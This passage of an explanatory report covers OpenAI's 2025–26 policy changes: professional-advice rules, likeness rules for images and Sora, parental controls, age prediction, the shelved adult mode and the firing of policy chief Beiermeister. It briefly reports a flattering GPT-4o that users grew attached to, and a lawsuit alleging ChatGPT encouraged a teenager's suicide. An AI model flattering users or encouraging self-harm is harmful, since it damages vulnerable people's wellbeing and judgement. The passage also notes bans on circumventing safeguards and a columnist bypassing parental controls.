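The new wording is stricter in some places and looser in others, occasionally within one rule. Requiring a licence is stricter than requiring someone to be "qualified", but "appropriate involvement" is vaguer than "review". A clinic could argue that a doctor who approved its chatbot's instructions once was appropriately involved, even if nobody read its answers to patients. OpenAI also removed financial advice as an example and dropped the requirement to tell people that AI had helped.

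The October text has no general ban on sexual content to replace the older one for developers, which left room for adult mode.

Outside researchers lost an exception that had let them test OpenAI's safeguards. The older rules let people circumvent the safeguards if the company supported the work or if it was research that followed OpenAI's publication policy. The October text bans "circumventing our safeguards" without an exception and adds a ban on "unsolicited safety testing". Someone who finds a way to make ChatGPT explain how to build a weapon could now lose their account, even if they were looking for flaws to report to the company. OpenAI may not punish such people in practice, but that is now up to the company.

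After dropping its military ban in 2024, OpenAI also began to require customers to get its approval for national security and intelligence work. This let it judge such customers one at a time.

The changelog doesn't list every change. In the copy from 3 October, OpenAI wrote that it would hold people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. By 7 November it had corrected this to "inappropriate use" without adding an entry to the changelog. This only fixed an error, but anyone who wants to know everything that changed has to compare the full texts.

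### Did ChatGPT stop giving medical and legal advice?

Many people first noticed the new rules when posts on Facebook and Instagram claimed that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (Fact Crescendo, 2025) traced the rumour to late October and found it false. Some of the professional press made a similar mistake. *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice* (Kang, 2025), published by the legal news service Law360, stated that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide any such advice, but left out the condition about a licensed professional. *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice* (Yona) treated the condition as new, although developers had needed a qualified professional's review since at least January 2024.

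People who spread the rumour also confused rules for users with rules for the model. Changing the usage policies does not retrain ChatGPT. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2024 that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, even though their makers' terms restricted such advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, responded that the model's behaviour had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same despite online*.

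OpenAI's old condition on professional advice was in its list of rules for developers. When OpenAI merged the lists, it applied the condition to everyone, including people asking about their own symptoms. The Decoder concluded that OpenAI had not recently changed how it handled sensitive topics, which is right about the model but slightly understates the change in the rules.

Whether that person breaks the rule by asking ChatGPT for a diagnosis depends on what "provision" means. OpenAI bans the "provision" of tailored advice, and someone asking about their own skin isn't providing advice to anybody. On this reading, which is the more natural one, the rule is for people such as a landlord who sells tenants legal letters written by ChatGPT.

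Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) instead saw the terms as a way to limit OpenAI's liability. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen said the company wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give legal advice, and OpenAI's terms make it harder to argue that one exists. Oliver Roberts of Holtzman Vogel thought OpenAI might countersue a user for breaking the terms, but doubted the wording would be enough to protect the company. He expected the terms to hurt people who represent themselves in court, since they would keep using ChatGPT anyway.

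OpenAI did not tell Bloomberg what it intended. Its wording changes are consistent with both purposes, because a rule requiring a clinic to involve a doctor also gives OpenAI a defence if the clinic doesn't. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* advised companies not to market their AI tools as a source of regulated professional guidance, and to update their internal rules.

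### Pictures and videos of real people

OpenAI changed its rules on depicting real people faster than its rules on advice, sometimes loosening them and sometimes tightening them. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to generate images of politicians. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates and President Biden in the month before that year's US presidential election.

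On 25 March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator inside GPT-4o and dropped its blanket refusal to depict public figures. In an addendum to the model's system card, its published safety report, the company said it would allow pictures of adult public figures but try to block photorealistic ones of minors. ChatGPT could refuse a request. If it didn't, automated classifiers checked the prompt, and another check examined the finished picture before the user saw it. These checks looked for violence, hateful imagery and erotic content, among other things. Public figures could also ask OpenAI to block their likeness.

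OpenAI introduced the change with a new product and did not link it to any incident. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended it two days later in an essay, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She wrote that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm, and argued that staff at an AI lab should not decide what people may create. OpenAI also did not want to decide who was important enough to protect, so it let the people depicted decide for themselves.

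Jang's argument works best for satire, where a politician's objection is a poor reason to refuse a cartoon. It works less well for a local councillor who learns about the opt-out only after a fake photograph has spread. Jang's essay ties the policy to model behaviour, which was a separate group from product policy. Fuller's colleagues probably reviewed the generator before launch, but neither document mentions them.

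Six months later, OpenAI set nearly the opposite default for video. It launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 with a feature called cameos, which put real people into AI-generated clips. To create a cameo, a user recorded a short video and audio sample, which OpenAI used to check their identity and copy their appearance and voice. Users chose who could use their cameo, and could later withdraw permission or delete videos others had made with it. OpenAI meant to block videos of living public figures unless they had created a cameo.

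OpenAI had let users depict historical figures, who were dead and could not give permission. Users soon made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused all depictions of him. OpenAI argued that there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that families should have the final say. It let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to block depictions of those figures.

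A second dispute concerned a living person, the actor Bryan Cranston. He found that Sora users had generated his voice and likeness without his consent, and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

The likeness rule in the October usage policies was already online on 3 October, so these disputes did not lead to it. OpenAI had a rule against using someone's likeness deceptively and a consent system for Sora, but Cranston's likeness still got through, so the fault was in the filters, which other teams build. OpenAI had deliberately allowed the depictions of King and then changed its mind.

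Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced some of the extra controls, including a way for people to keep their cameo out of political videos. The product policy team's job advertisements listed Sora among the products, and the likeness rule belongs to that team. No source shows who decided that depicting dead people required no consent.

### Parental controls and teenagers

OpenAI added safeguards for teenagers after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it promised parental controls and admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations.

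OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and both have to agree. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals. Only the parent can switch off these protections. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its voice mode, memory or image generation.

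Parents cannot read their teenagers' conversations. If OpenAI's systems detect possible signs of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. When the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. This gives teenagers some privacy, but parents have to rely on the detection system and on the reviewers' speed.

The parental controls protect only families who use them, and a teenager can refuse the invitation or accept it and then open another account. In October 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the controls within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. OpenAI was already working on age prediction, which would apply protections without a parent having to set them up.

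OpenAI's announcement named outside partners, including the child advocacy group Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but did not credit an internal team. The new rules for minors in the usage policies are easier to attribute, since the product policy team is responsible for that document. Both the rules and the controls cover sexual or violent roleplay, dangerous challenges and pressure about body shape, so whoever built the controls probably worked from the same list of risks as the people who wrote the rules.

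In November, seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of causing deaths or psychological harm. Most of the alleged victims were adults. According to NBC News, OpenAI responded to the Raine family's complaint later that month by arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. It cited terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

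The lawyers had described this kind of defence to Bloomberg a few days earlier. It is much less persuasive when the user is a suicidal child. The ban on promoting or facilitating suicide is useful against someone who runs a forum urging others to die. But a person in crisis is unlikely to consult the usage policies, and breaking them is itself a sign that the person needs help.

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, such as giving the user as much freedom as possible, and encourage support from people offline. The model policy team is responsible for the Model Spec, so product policy could at most have advised on the change.

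### How OpenAI enforced the rules

A rule for users has little effect unless OpenAI notices when someone breaks it. Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024 that it was unclear how closely AI companies monitored their users. They did find that OpenAI had banned a developer who built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and had later threatened to ban people who tried to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning. They knew of no company that had gone to court over its rules on responsible use, so in practice the worst a user risked was losing their account.

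OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that when its systems detected someone planning to hurt other people, they sent the conversation to a small team trained on the usage policies. The reviewers could ban the account and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

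The product policy team helps set the penalties. In Frazier and Fuller's interview, Fuller said the aim was to help people do the right thing rather than to penalise them. That aim favours warnings over bans for minor violations. OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and in its October 2025 policies it promised to "work to make things right".

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user in British Columbia whose conversations its systems had flagged for violence. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, The Wall Street Journal reported the following February. OpenAI did not contact the police because it decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and the decision not to contact the police drew severe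 criticism. OpenAI later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

Detection and human review had both worked in that case, at least well enough to find a violation. The threshold for calling the police failed, and so did the ban, which a determined person could evade by signing up again. Product policy writes enforcement standards, but no report has established which team set that threshold or whether Beiermeister took part in the discussion.

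NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, noted in its *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024) that OpenAI had committed to a set of child safety principles for generative AI. OpenAI's clearest published figures are for its reports of apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Wired's *OpenAI's Child Exploitation Reports Increased Sharply This Year* (2025).

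OpenAI told Wired that it had invested in its ability to review and act on reports, that more of its products now accepted uploaded images, and that it had more users. Each of these changes would increase the number of reports even if people behaved as before, so an eightyfold increase in reports does not mean that abuse rose eightyfold.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks engaged in organised misuse since February 2024, including propaganda campaigns and scams. Its intelligence and investigations team does that work. Neither set of figures includes how many ordinary users OpenAI warned or banned, or how often appeals succeeded, so outsiders can't judge whether its enforcement was too harsh or too lenient.

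Mistakes are certain at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week. No small team can read all of those conversations, so automated systems have to select which ones a person sees.

### More freedom for adults, less for minors

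Sam Altman had explained many of these changes on 16 September 2025, in an essay called *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that OpenAI described its approach internally as "Treat our adult users like adults". An adult who wanted ChatGPT to flirt should get that, and a novelist should get help with a story in which a character commits suicide. ChatGPT would refuse both requests from teenagers. OpenAI would also try to contact a suicidal teenager's parents, and the authorities if it could not reach the parents and the danger was immediate.

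The rules partly fit this pattern. Adults were allowed to make pictures of politicians, while the usage policies went from one line about children under 13 to eight bans covering everyone under 18. But adults also faced new limits on depicting other people, testing OpenAI's safeguards and giving professional advice. OpenAI loosened its rules most where it thought adults were risking only their own comfort or judgement.

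When Fuller wrote Meta's rule on nudity, the company had no age gate, so adults and young teenagers got the same rule. With separate rules, OpenAI could permit more for adults than for children, as long as it could tell them apart. An adult mistaken for a teenager would be refused a flirtatious conversation or help with a novel. If OpenAI mistook a child for an adult, the child would get the adult version of ChatGPT, and that mistake became more serious with every freedom OpenAI added for adults.

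## What was adult mode, and what did she object to?

Erotica was the most disputed of the freedoms OpenAI planned for adults. The company had banned it in 2021, after seeing what one customer's users did with a model that would write it.

### The ban

Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team that spring. In a New York Times essay (condensed in DT Next as *Moral hazard*), he described a prominent customer whose text-based role-playing game used OpenAI's technology to write interactive stories. Many of the stories turned into sexual fantasies, including encounters with children and violent abductions. Players started some of these fantasies, and the model started others. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

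After months of debate about users' freedom, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler wrote that his team was worried about how intensely people became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. The team thought that volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for someone with mental health problems. It didn't want to police morals, but it had no tools for managing erotic use safely, so it decided not to allow it yet.

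Adler wrote this account more than four years after the events, in an essay arguing that OpenAI had not shown it was ready to lift the ban. His account still offers a test for lifting it. If OpenAI banned erotica because it lacked the tools, it could reasonably allow erotica once it had them.

### The rule loosens

The first version of the Model Spec, in May 2024, kept the ban. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quoted the rule that the model should not serve content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as erotica, extreme gore or slurs. But in a comment below the rule, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". After this attracted attention, a spokesperson said, "We have no intention to create AI-generated pornography," Quartz reported. TechSpot later attributed that line to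 Altman. The spokesperson added that OpenAI did want to explore conversations about sexuality, so the company was already distinguishing these from pornography.

Altman publicly backed users' requests for a "grown-up mode" that December, according to TechYes. Two months later, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and sorted difficult content into three groups:

- Prohibited content was sexual content involving minors. The model could not produce it, or even translate or summarise it for a user who supplied the text.
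- Restricted content included hazardous information and sensitive personal data. The model could rework such material if the user supplied it.
- Sensitive content included erotica and gore, which the model could write in appropriate contexts.

Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quoted the revised document as stating that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". OpenAI called the change a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). The company wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions".

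The new rule allowed erotica only in an appropriate context, and OpenAI had no reliable way to tell whether a user was an adult, so ChatGPT did not start writing it for anyone who asked. In a thread on the company's forum, *Enable Age-Appropriate Erotic Content*, a user argued that OpenAI had already permitted erotica in principle and only had to build the opt-in settings and age gates. That was a fair reading of the document, but the age gate turned out to be hard to build.

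### Altman's announcement

Altman announced the change on X on 14 October 2025. According to 404 Media, he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said the company had now mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax the restrictions. In December, as it introduced age gating more fully, it would allow "erotica for verified adults" under its principle to "treat adult users like adults".

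The erotica got most of the attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* that critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE). Altman replied the next day that he had meant erotica as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its plan to the way society restricts R-rated films.

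Many of his own staff were surprised too. The Wall Street Journal, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, reported that Altman gave employees no warning and posted only hours after OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Futurism reported that the promise also surprised executives and that an imminent launch was out of the question.

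In the review process that Fuller had described that summer, a team brings its idea to product policy, and the company agrees on mitigations before launch. But Altman publicly promised to release adult mode in a particular month before many of the people who had to make it safe knew about the promise. OpenAI had been considering the idea since at least May 2024, so product policy may have discussed it earlier. After 14 October, though, anyone at the company who objected to adult mode was also asking the chief executive to break a public promise.

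### Text only

OpenAI planned to let ChatGPT produce sexually explicit text, but not erotic images, audio or video. A company spokesperson described this as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

This limit avoided some of the worst risks, such as people using adult mode to make naked pictures of classmates or photorealistic images of child abuse. But it did little to reduce the danger Adler had described, because people become attached to a chatbot by talking to it. The game that led OpenAI to ban erotica was also text-based.

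OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December as planned. That month Fidji Simo, the head of applications, said she expected it in the first quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts*. OpenAI postponed it again in early March and shelved it later that month.

### How the age gate worked

OpenAI chose to estimate most users' ages and check only some of them, rather than ask everyone for identification. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out the plan four weeks before Altman's announcement. The company began introducing the system worldwide on 20 January 2026, about two weeks after it fired Beiermeister.

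OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. The model considers how long the account has existed, what time of day its owner is usually active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they have given. If the owner is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits much the same content as it does for teenagers with parental controls, including sexual roleplay.

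When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has too little information, it gives them the under-18 version. An adult given that version by mistake can regain full access by taking a selfie through Persona, an identity verification company.

Suppose a teacher opens a new account and uses it every afternoon to prepare algebra lessons. The model may well classify the teacher as a teenager, because the account is new, active after school and full of homework questions. But if a 16-year-old opened her account two years ago with a false birth date and uses it late at night to plan a small online business, her signals look like an adult's.

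The rule for doubtful cases helps when the model's age estimate is uncertain, but not when the model gives a 16-year-old a high probability of being an adult. New accounts also have almost no history, so a strict reading of the rule would put every new adult in the teenage version until they took a selfie or had used ChatGPT for a while.

People are also much more likely to correct a mistake that restricts them than one that gives them too much freedom. The teacher will notice that ChatGPT is refusing requests and has a reason to complain, while the 16-year-old has no reason to tell OpenAI about its mistake.

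### Twelve million teenagers

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together, these figures give a rough idea of how many minors could have reached adult mode:

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million a week

Neither number comes from OpenAI's published documents, and the error rate may have changed. The Decoder wrote that the system had made this many mistakes "at times", and Engadget wrote "at one point", so 12 per cent may be one of its worse results. Even if OpenAI had halved the rate before launch, the same calculation would give 6 million.

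The twelve million also includes many minors who could have got into adult mode but would never have tried. The calculation assumes that OpenAI would let in anyone it classed as an adult without asking for further proof. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, and if that meant requiring a selfie from every user, far fewer teenagers would have passed.

OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be completely foolproof. Even if both statements are true, a low error rate could still let in millions of minors. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in January 2026, roughly 700 million of them adults. If the system let in all of those adults and 12 million minors, minors would make up less than 2 per cent of the people it let in. A website with 10,000 users could handle errors at that rate by hand, but OpenAI would have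 too many.

OpenAI could have reduced the number by being stricter. A system like this typically scores each account on how likely its owner is to be under 18, and the company treats anyone who scores above a chosen cut-off as a minor. Lowering the cut-off catches more teenagers, but it also catches more adults who behave like them, such as the teacher. The table shows how this could work with 100 million minors and 700 million adults. Only the 12 per cent comes from the Journal's reporting, and the other percentages are invented for illustration.

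| Cut-off | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12% (12 million) | 2% (14 million) |
| Medium | 6% (6 million) | 6% (42 million) |
| Strict | 2% (2 million) | 15% (105 million) |

ChatGPT has about seven times as many adult users as minors, so each percentage point of error among adults affects about seven times as many people. In this example, moving from the loose setting to the strict one keeps out 10 million more minors but also puts 91 million more adults in the teenage version.

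Adults wrongly classified as minors would have to send a selfie or accept a more limited ChatGPT. Soon after the system's release, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that it had already tagged some adults as teenagers, and that these users saw the check as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI was getting these complaints while its system was also letting through too many minors.

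A better model could reduce both errors at once. OpenAI said it was using the rollout to learn which signals improved accuracy. But people use ChatGPT in much the same way just before and just after they turn 18, so no model that relies on behaviour can cleanly separate minors from adults.

### What Beiermeister objected to

Beiermeister's objections became public in February 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported on her dismissal. People the newspaper did not name said she had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode and worried it would harm users. She also believed that OpenAI's mechanisms for stopping child-exploitation content were not effective enough and that the company could not sufficiently "wall off adult content from teens", according to passages of the article reproduced in *OpenAI Executive Who Opposed 'Adult Mode' Fired for Sexual Discrimination* (Stephens, 2026).

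Similar accounts from other outlets, including Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* and Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), summarise the Journal's article, so they don't confirm it independently. The evidence is what several people remember her telling colleagues. Those colleagues may have included executives, since she was a vice president, but the accounts don't establish whether she put her objections in writing or took them to Altman.

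The Journal's sources also described her as one of a wave of people who joined from Meta in mid-2024 and saw themselves as trying to change technology companies from the inside. That would help explain why she opposed a product the chief executive had already promised, though it is also how sympathetic colleagues might describe her.

Her worry about harm to users probably overlapped with that of OpenAI researchers who had studied unhealthy attachments to chatbots. According to the Journal's sources, the researchers thought sexual content could intensify some people's feelings for an AI persona they see as a companion. The Decoder reported that employees also warned of compulsive use, users wanting ever more extreme material, and chatbots displacing real relationships.

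Some users were strongly attached to ChatGPT even without erotica. When OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some people were distraught. 404 Media quoted one who wrote, "I literally talk to nobody". Their reaction shows that the product already had vulnerable adult users, whom an age gate would not protect, though it doesn't prove that erotica would make such attachments worse.

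Altman replied that OpenAI had mitigated the mental health problems. Adler thought he had given little evidence for this. In late October, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, but Adler pointed out that it had left out earlier figures, so outsiders couldn't tell whether things had improved. He wanted the company to publish these figures regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would have helped OpenAI's case if Altman was right.

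**Child-exploitation content.** This objection was about what ChatGPT might write, even for a user who really was an adult. OpenAI bans child sexual abuse material, whether or not AI made it, as well as grooming and other content that sexualises people under 18. Beiermeister's team was responsible for those rules. She reportedly had doubts about the mechanisms that enforce them, which her team also helped design, according to the Journal.

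Allowing erotica makes it harder for those mechanisms to work. If ChatGPT refuses all sexual stories, a filter can block one without working out how old the characters are. Once erotica is allowed, the filter has to distinguish a story about two adults from one about an adult and a child. A user might give a character's age 50 messages before the sex scene, or never give it and mention only a school uniform. A filter strict enough to catch such stories about children would also block one about two teachers.

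OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking child abuse and non-consensual scenarios, according to The Decoder. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated illegal child sexual abuse material when users asked for it, and people could still make non-consensual sexualised images after a safety patch, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). The comparison with Grok is imperfect because adult mode would not have made images, but OpenAI had itself seen text stories depicting child abuse in 2021.

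The misclassification figures give her third objection, about teenagers, the strongest support. They became public about two months after she left, so she was either relying on internal results or making a good guess. The usage policies she oversaw also forbid customers to expose minors to sexual content, which OpenAI itself would have done if adult mode had let in even a small share of underage users.

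Her objections about child-exploitation content and teenagers were reasons to delay, since a better filter or age gate could in principle have resolved them. If she thought erotic conversation would harm some adults however well the filters worked, that was a reason not to launch at all, and the review Fuller described had no step for making that decision.

### The case for adult mode

Written erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and bookshops sell it without screening buyers for loneliness. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT to write, ask questions and think about their lives, and sex is part of many of those lives. A company that refuses to discuss sex explicitly with any of them is applying its own standard of decency to people who never agreed to it. Altman wrote that as AI becomes more important to people, letting them use it in the ways they want is "an important part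 of our mission", according to Fortune (2025).

Fuller, who worked in Beiermeister's team, had given a similar reason for his personal view that adults should be able to see legal nudity. He told Frazier that private companies perhaps should not be "censoring legal content for you when you like it and it's not hurting you". He was not talking about erotic chat there, but he also said that people should be able to choose what kind of AI they talk to, and should know if they are talking to a raunchy one. An opt-in adult mode would meet that condition better than a model that wrote erotica or refused depending on how the user phrased the request.

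Fuller thought people had spent too much energy on chatbots that used naughty words, and too little on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. On this view, a safety team should spend its limited time on harms that could kill many people. Adult mode arguably worked against that goal, because building it safely took up the time of the people working on age prediction and filters.

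Another argument for adult mode is that people were already having these conversations. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post published after OpenAI said it was exploring the idea, noted that people were sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the app's warnings. An official mode would let OpenAI write rules for those conversations, including rules about consent, and watch for signs that someone was becoming dependent. A ban also sends some adults to rival chatbots, which may have weaker safeguards. Beiermeister's concerns about harm don't fully answer this argument, because adult mode should be compared with what lonely adults would use without it.

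OpenAI also had a commercial reason for adult mode. Altman suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder, and TechSpot noted that OpenAI expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026. Fuller had described growth as a legitimate influence on product policy, so commercial benefit was a legitimate argument inside the company. The commercial motive also gave outsiders a reason to want evidence of safety from someone other than OpenAI.

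The argument from adult freedom is a strong answer to people who object to erotica as such, but a weaker one to Beiermeister, whose reported objections were about harm and about children. Fuller's own version applies only if the content isn't hurting the person, which was the point in dispute. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to its user, remember what she said last week and tell her that it loves her. Adults' freedom also doesn't require every company to sell erotica. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, decided that its own chatbots would not offer it, and adults who wanted it could go elsewhere.

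OpenAI could have addressed part of her objection by requiring a selfie or an identity document from everyone who wanted adult mode, regardless of the age its model had estimated. This would have kept out most teenagers, except those who used an adult's account or selfie. But adults would have had to give up some privacy. Some already disliked sending a selfie to get ordinary ChatGPT back, and more would have hesitated to link their face to their sexual fantasies. The check also would not have protected adults who fell in love with the chatbot.

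## Why was she fired, and what is disputed?

OpenAI fired Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The firing became public on 10 February, when The Wall Street Journal reported it.

Press accounts do not give the exact date of the dismissal or the reason for the leave. People take leave because of illness or a new baby, and companies sometimes put employees on leave while investigating a complaint, so the leave alone does not indicate why she was fired.

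### What each side has said

Landymore reported that Beiermeister told the Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." In that statement, she did not say why she thought OpenAI had fired her or accuse the company of retaliation.

OpenAI praised her "valuable contributions" and denied that her departure was related to "any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo. That denial is broad enough to cover her doubts about child safety as well as adult mode, but it is not a denial that she raised them.

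The quoted statement doesn't mention discrimination either. In February, Newser attributed the claim that she was fired for discrimination to the Journal's sources, while Gizmodo wrote that Beiermeister "was told" this was the reason. In June, To Vima reported that OpenAI said it had based the dismissal on allegations of sexual discrimination. OpenAI therefore appears to stand by this explanation, but it has not said publicly whether it found the allegations true.

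Most of the other details, including the early January date and her opposition to adult mode, come from people the Journal did not name. So does the account of who accused her. TechSpot, citing the Journal's sources, wrote that a male colleague made the accusation himself. Gizmodo and Newser wrote only that the alleged discrimination was against a male colleague, which leaves open whether he or someone else reported it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the sources were Beiermeister's friends, managers who wanted her gone, or people with no stake in the matter.

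### What is still private

Neither side has published the complaint, so it is unclear what Beiermeister allegedly did. Sex discrimination at work means treating someone worse because of their sex, and the law protects men as well as women. For example, a manager could discriminate by denying a man a promotion or giving women the best projects because of their sex.

OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether it investigated the complaint, who decided to fire her, or whether she had a chance to respond. The terms of her exit are private too, including any severance pay, any shares she kept in the company, and any agreement not to discuss some subjects.

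OpenAI has used non-disparagement agreements before. William Saunders, a former member of its Superalignment team, told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company, according to the San Francisco Public Press. They also had to keep the agreement secret. In May 2024, OpenAI had said it would remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, but it could still have negotiated separate terms with a vice president.

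By early December 2026, no lawsuit by Beiermeister against OpenAI or settlement between them had become public. This is only weak evidence that she had no case, because companies often settle such disputes confidentially or send them to private arbitration, and California employees generally have three years to sue under the state's main whistleblower law.

That August, OpenAI settled a discrimination case unrelated to Beiermeister. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had accused the company of favouring temporary visa holders over US workers for jobs.

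### Errors in the coverage

OpenAI fired Beiermeister before February, when the news came out, but some reports give the impression that it fired her that month. KFGO, an American radio station, listed her dismissal among "alarm bells" from three AI employees "this week".

The Journal's sources described objections that Beiermeister made to colleagues, and no public statement by her against adult mode has surfaced from before or after her dismissal. TechSpot, however, wrote that she had "spoken out against" adult mode and compared her with an engineer whom Ubisoft let go after he publicly criticised its return-to-work policy.

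Beiermeister was the person accused in the sex discrimination complaint, not the person who filed it.

The Ukrainian outlet Babel changed the accusation, writing in its English version that a colleague had accused her of "sexual harassment". Harassment suggests unwanted advances or sexual remarks, but the Journal's reporting, as other outlets relayed it, suggests neither. Babel also wrote that the accusation came shortly before she criticised adult mode. The other accounts do not establish that order, which is important for working out why OpenAI fired her.

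### Misconduct, retaliation or both

OpenAI may simply have received a complaint, found it justified and fired her for it. The company gave a specific reason that she could challenge in court, which supports this reading. If it had only wanted to get rid of a critic, it could have eliminated her job by reorganising her team, with less risk of embarrassment. Newser reported that other employees and members of OpenAI's council on well-being had also opposed adult mode, and none of these accounts mentions the company dismissing them.

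But Beiermeister was a bigger obstacle than most of those critics because she led the team that wrote the usage policies and was opposing something the chief executive had publicly promised. An accusation of discrimination, unlike an ordinary reorganisation, would also damage her credibility if she later criticised the product.

Landymore called the firing "shady" and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the peer-mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister had started in early 2025. In the programme, women from across OpenAI discussed their careers in small groups. Landymore also noted that the Trump administration was pressing companies over diversity programmes and that OpenAI was close to the administration. He gave no evidence that the complaint concerned the programme. Even if it did, a man might have sincerely felt excluded, or an executive might have used his complaint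 as an excuse to fire her.

OpenAI could also have been both acting on a genuine complaint and retaliating against Beiermeister. For example, a company might normally give a manager a warning for an unfair remark about a man on her team, but fire her instead because its executives are tired of arguing with her about a product.

The timing is not enough to determine whether OpenAI fired Beiermeister for misconduct, dissent or both. The company dismissed her less than three months after Altman's promise of erotica, which looks suspicious, but raising objections was part of her job, so almost any firing date would have fallen soon after one.

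Other evidence could separate the explanations much better, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Would suggest misconduct | Would suggest retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the complaint | Before she opposed adult mode | Soon after she clashed with executives over it |
| Investigation | An independent investigator heard both sides and upheld the complaint | Executives decided to fire her before anyone investigated |
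| Similar cases | OpenAI fired other managers for the same conduct | Other managers received only a warning |
| Messages between decision-makers | They discussed the complaint | They discussed her objections to adult mode |
| OpenAI's explanation | It stayed the same | It changed when she questioned it |

A mix of these results would suggest mixed motives, for instance if an investigator upheld the complaint but executives chose a much harsher penalty than usual.

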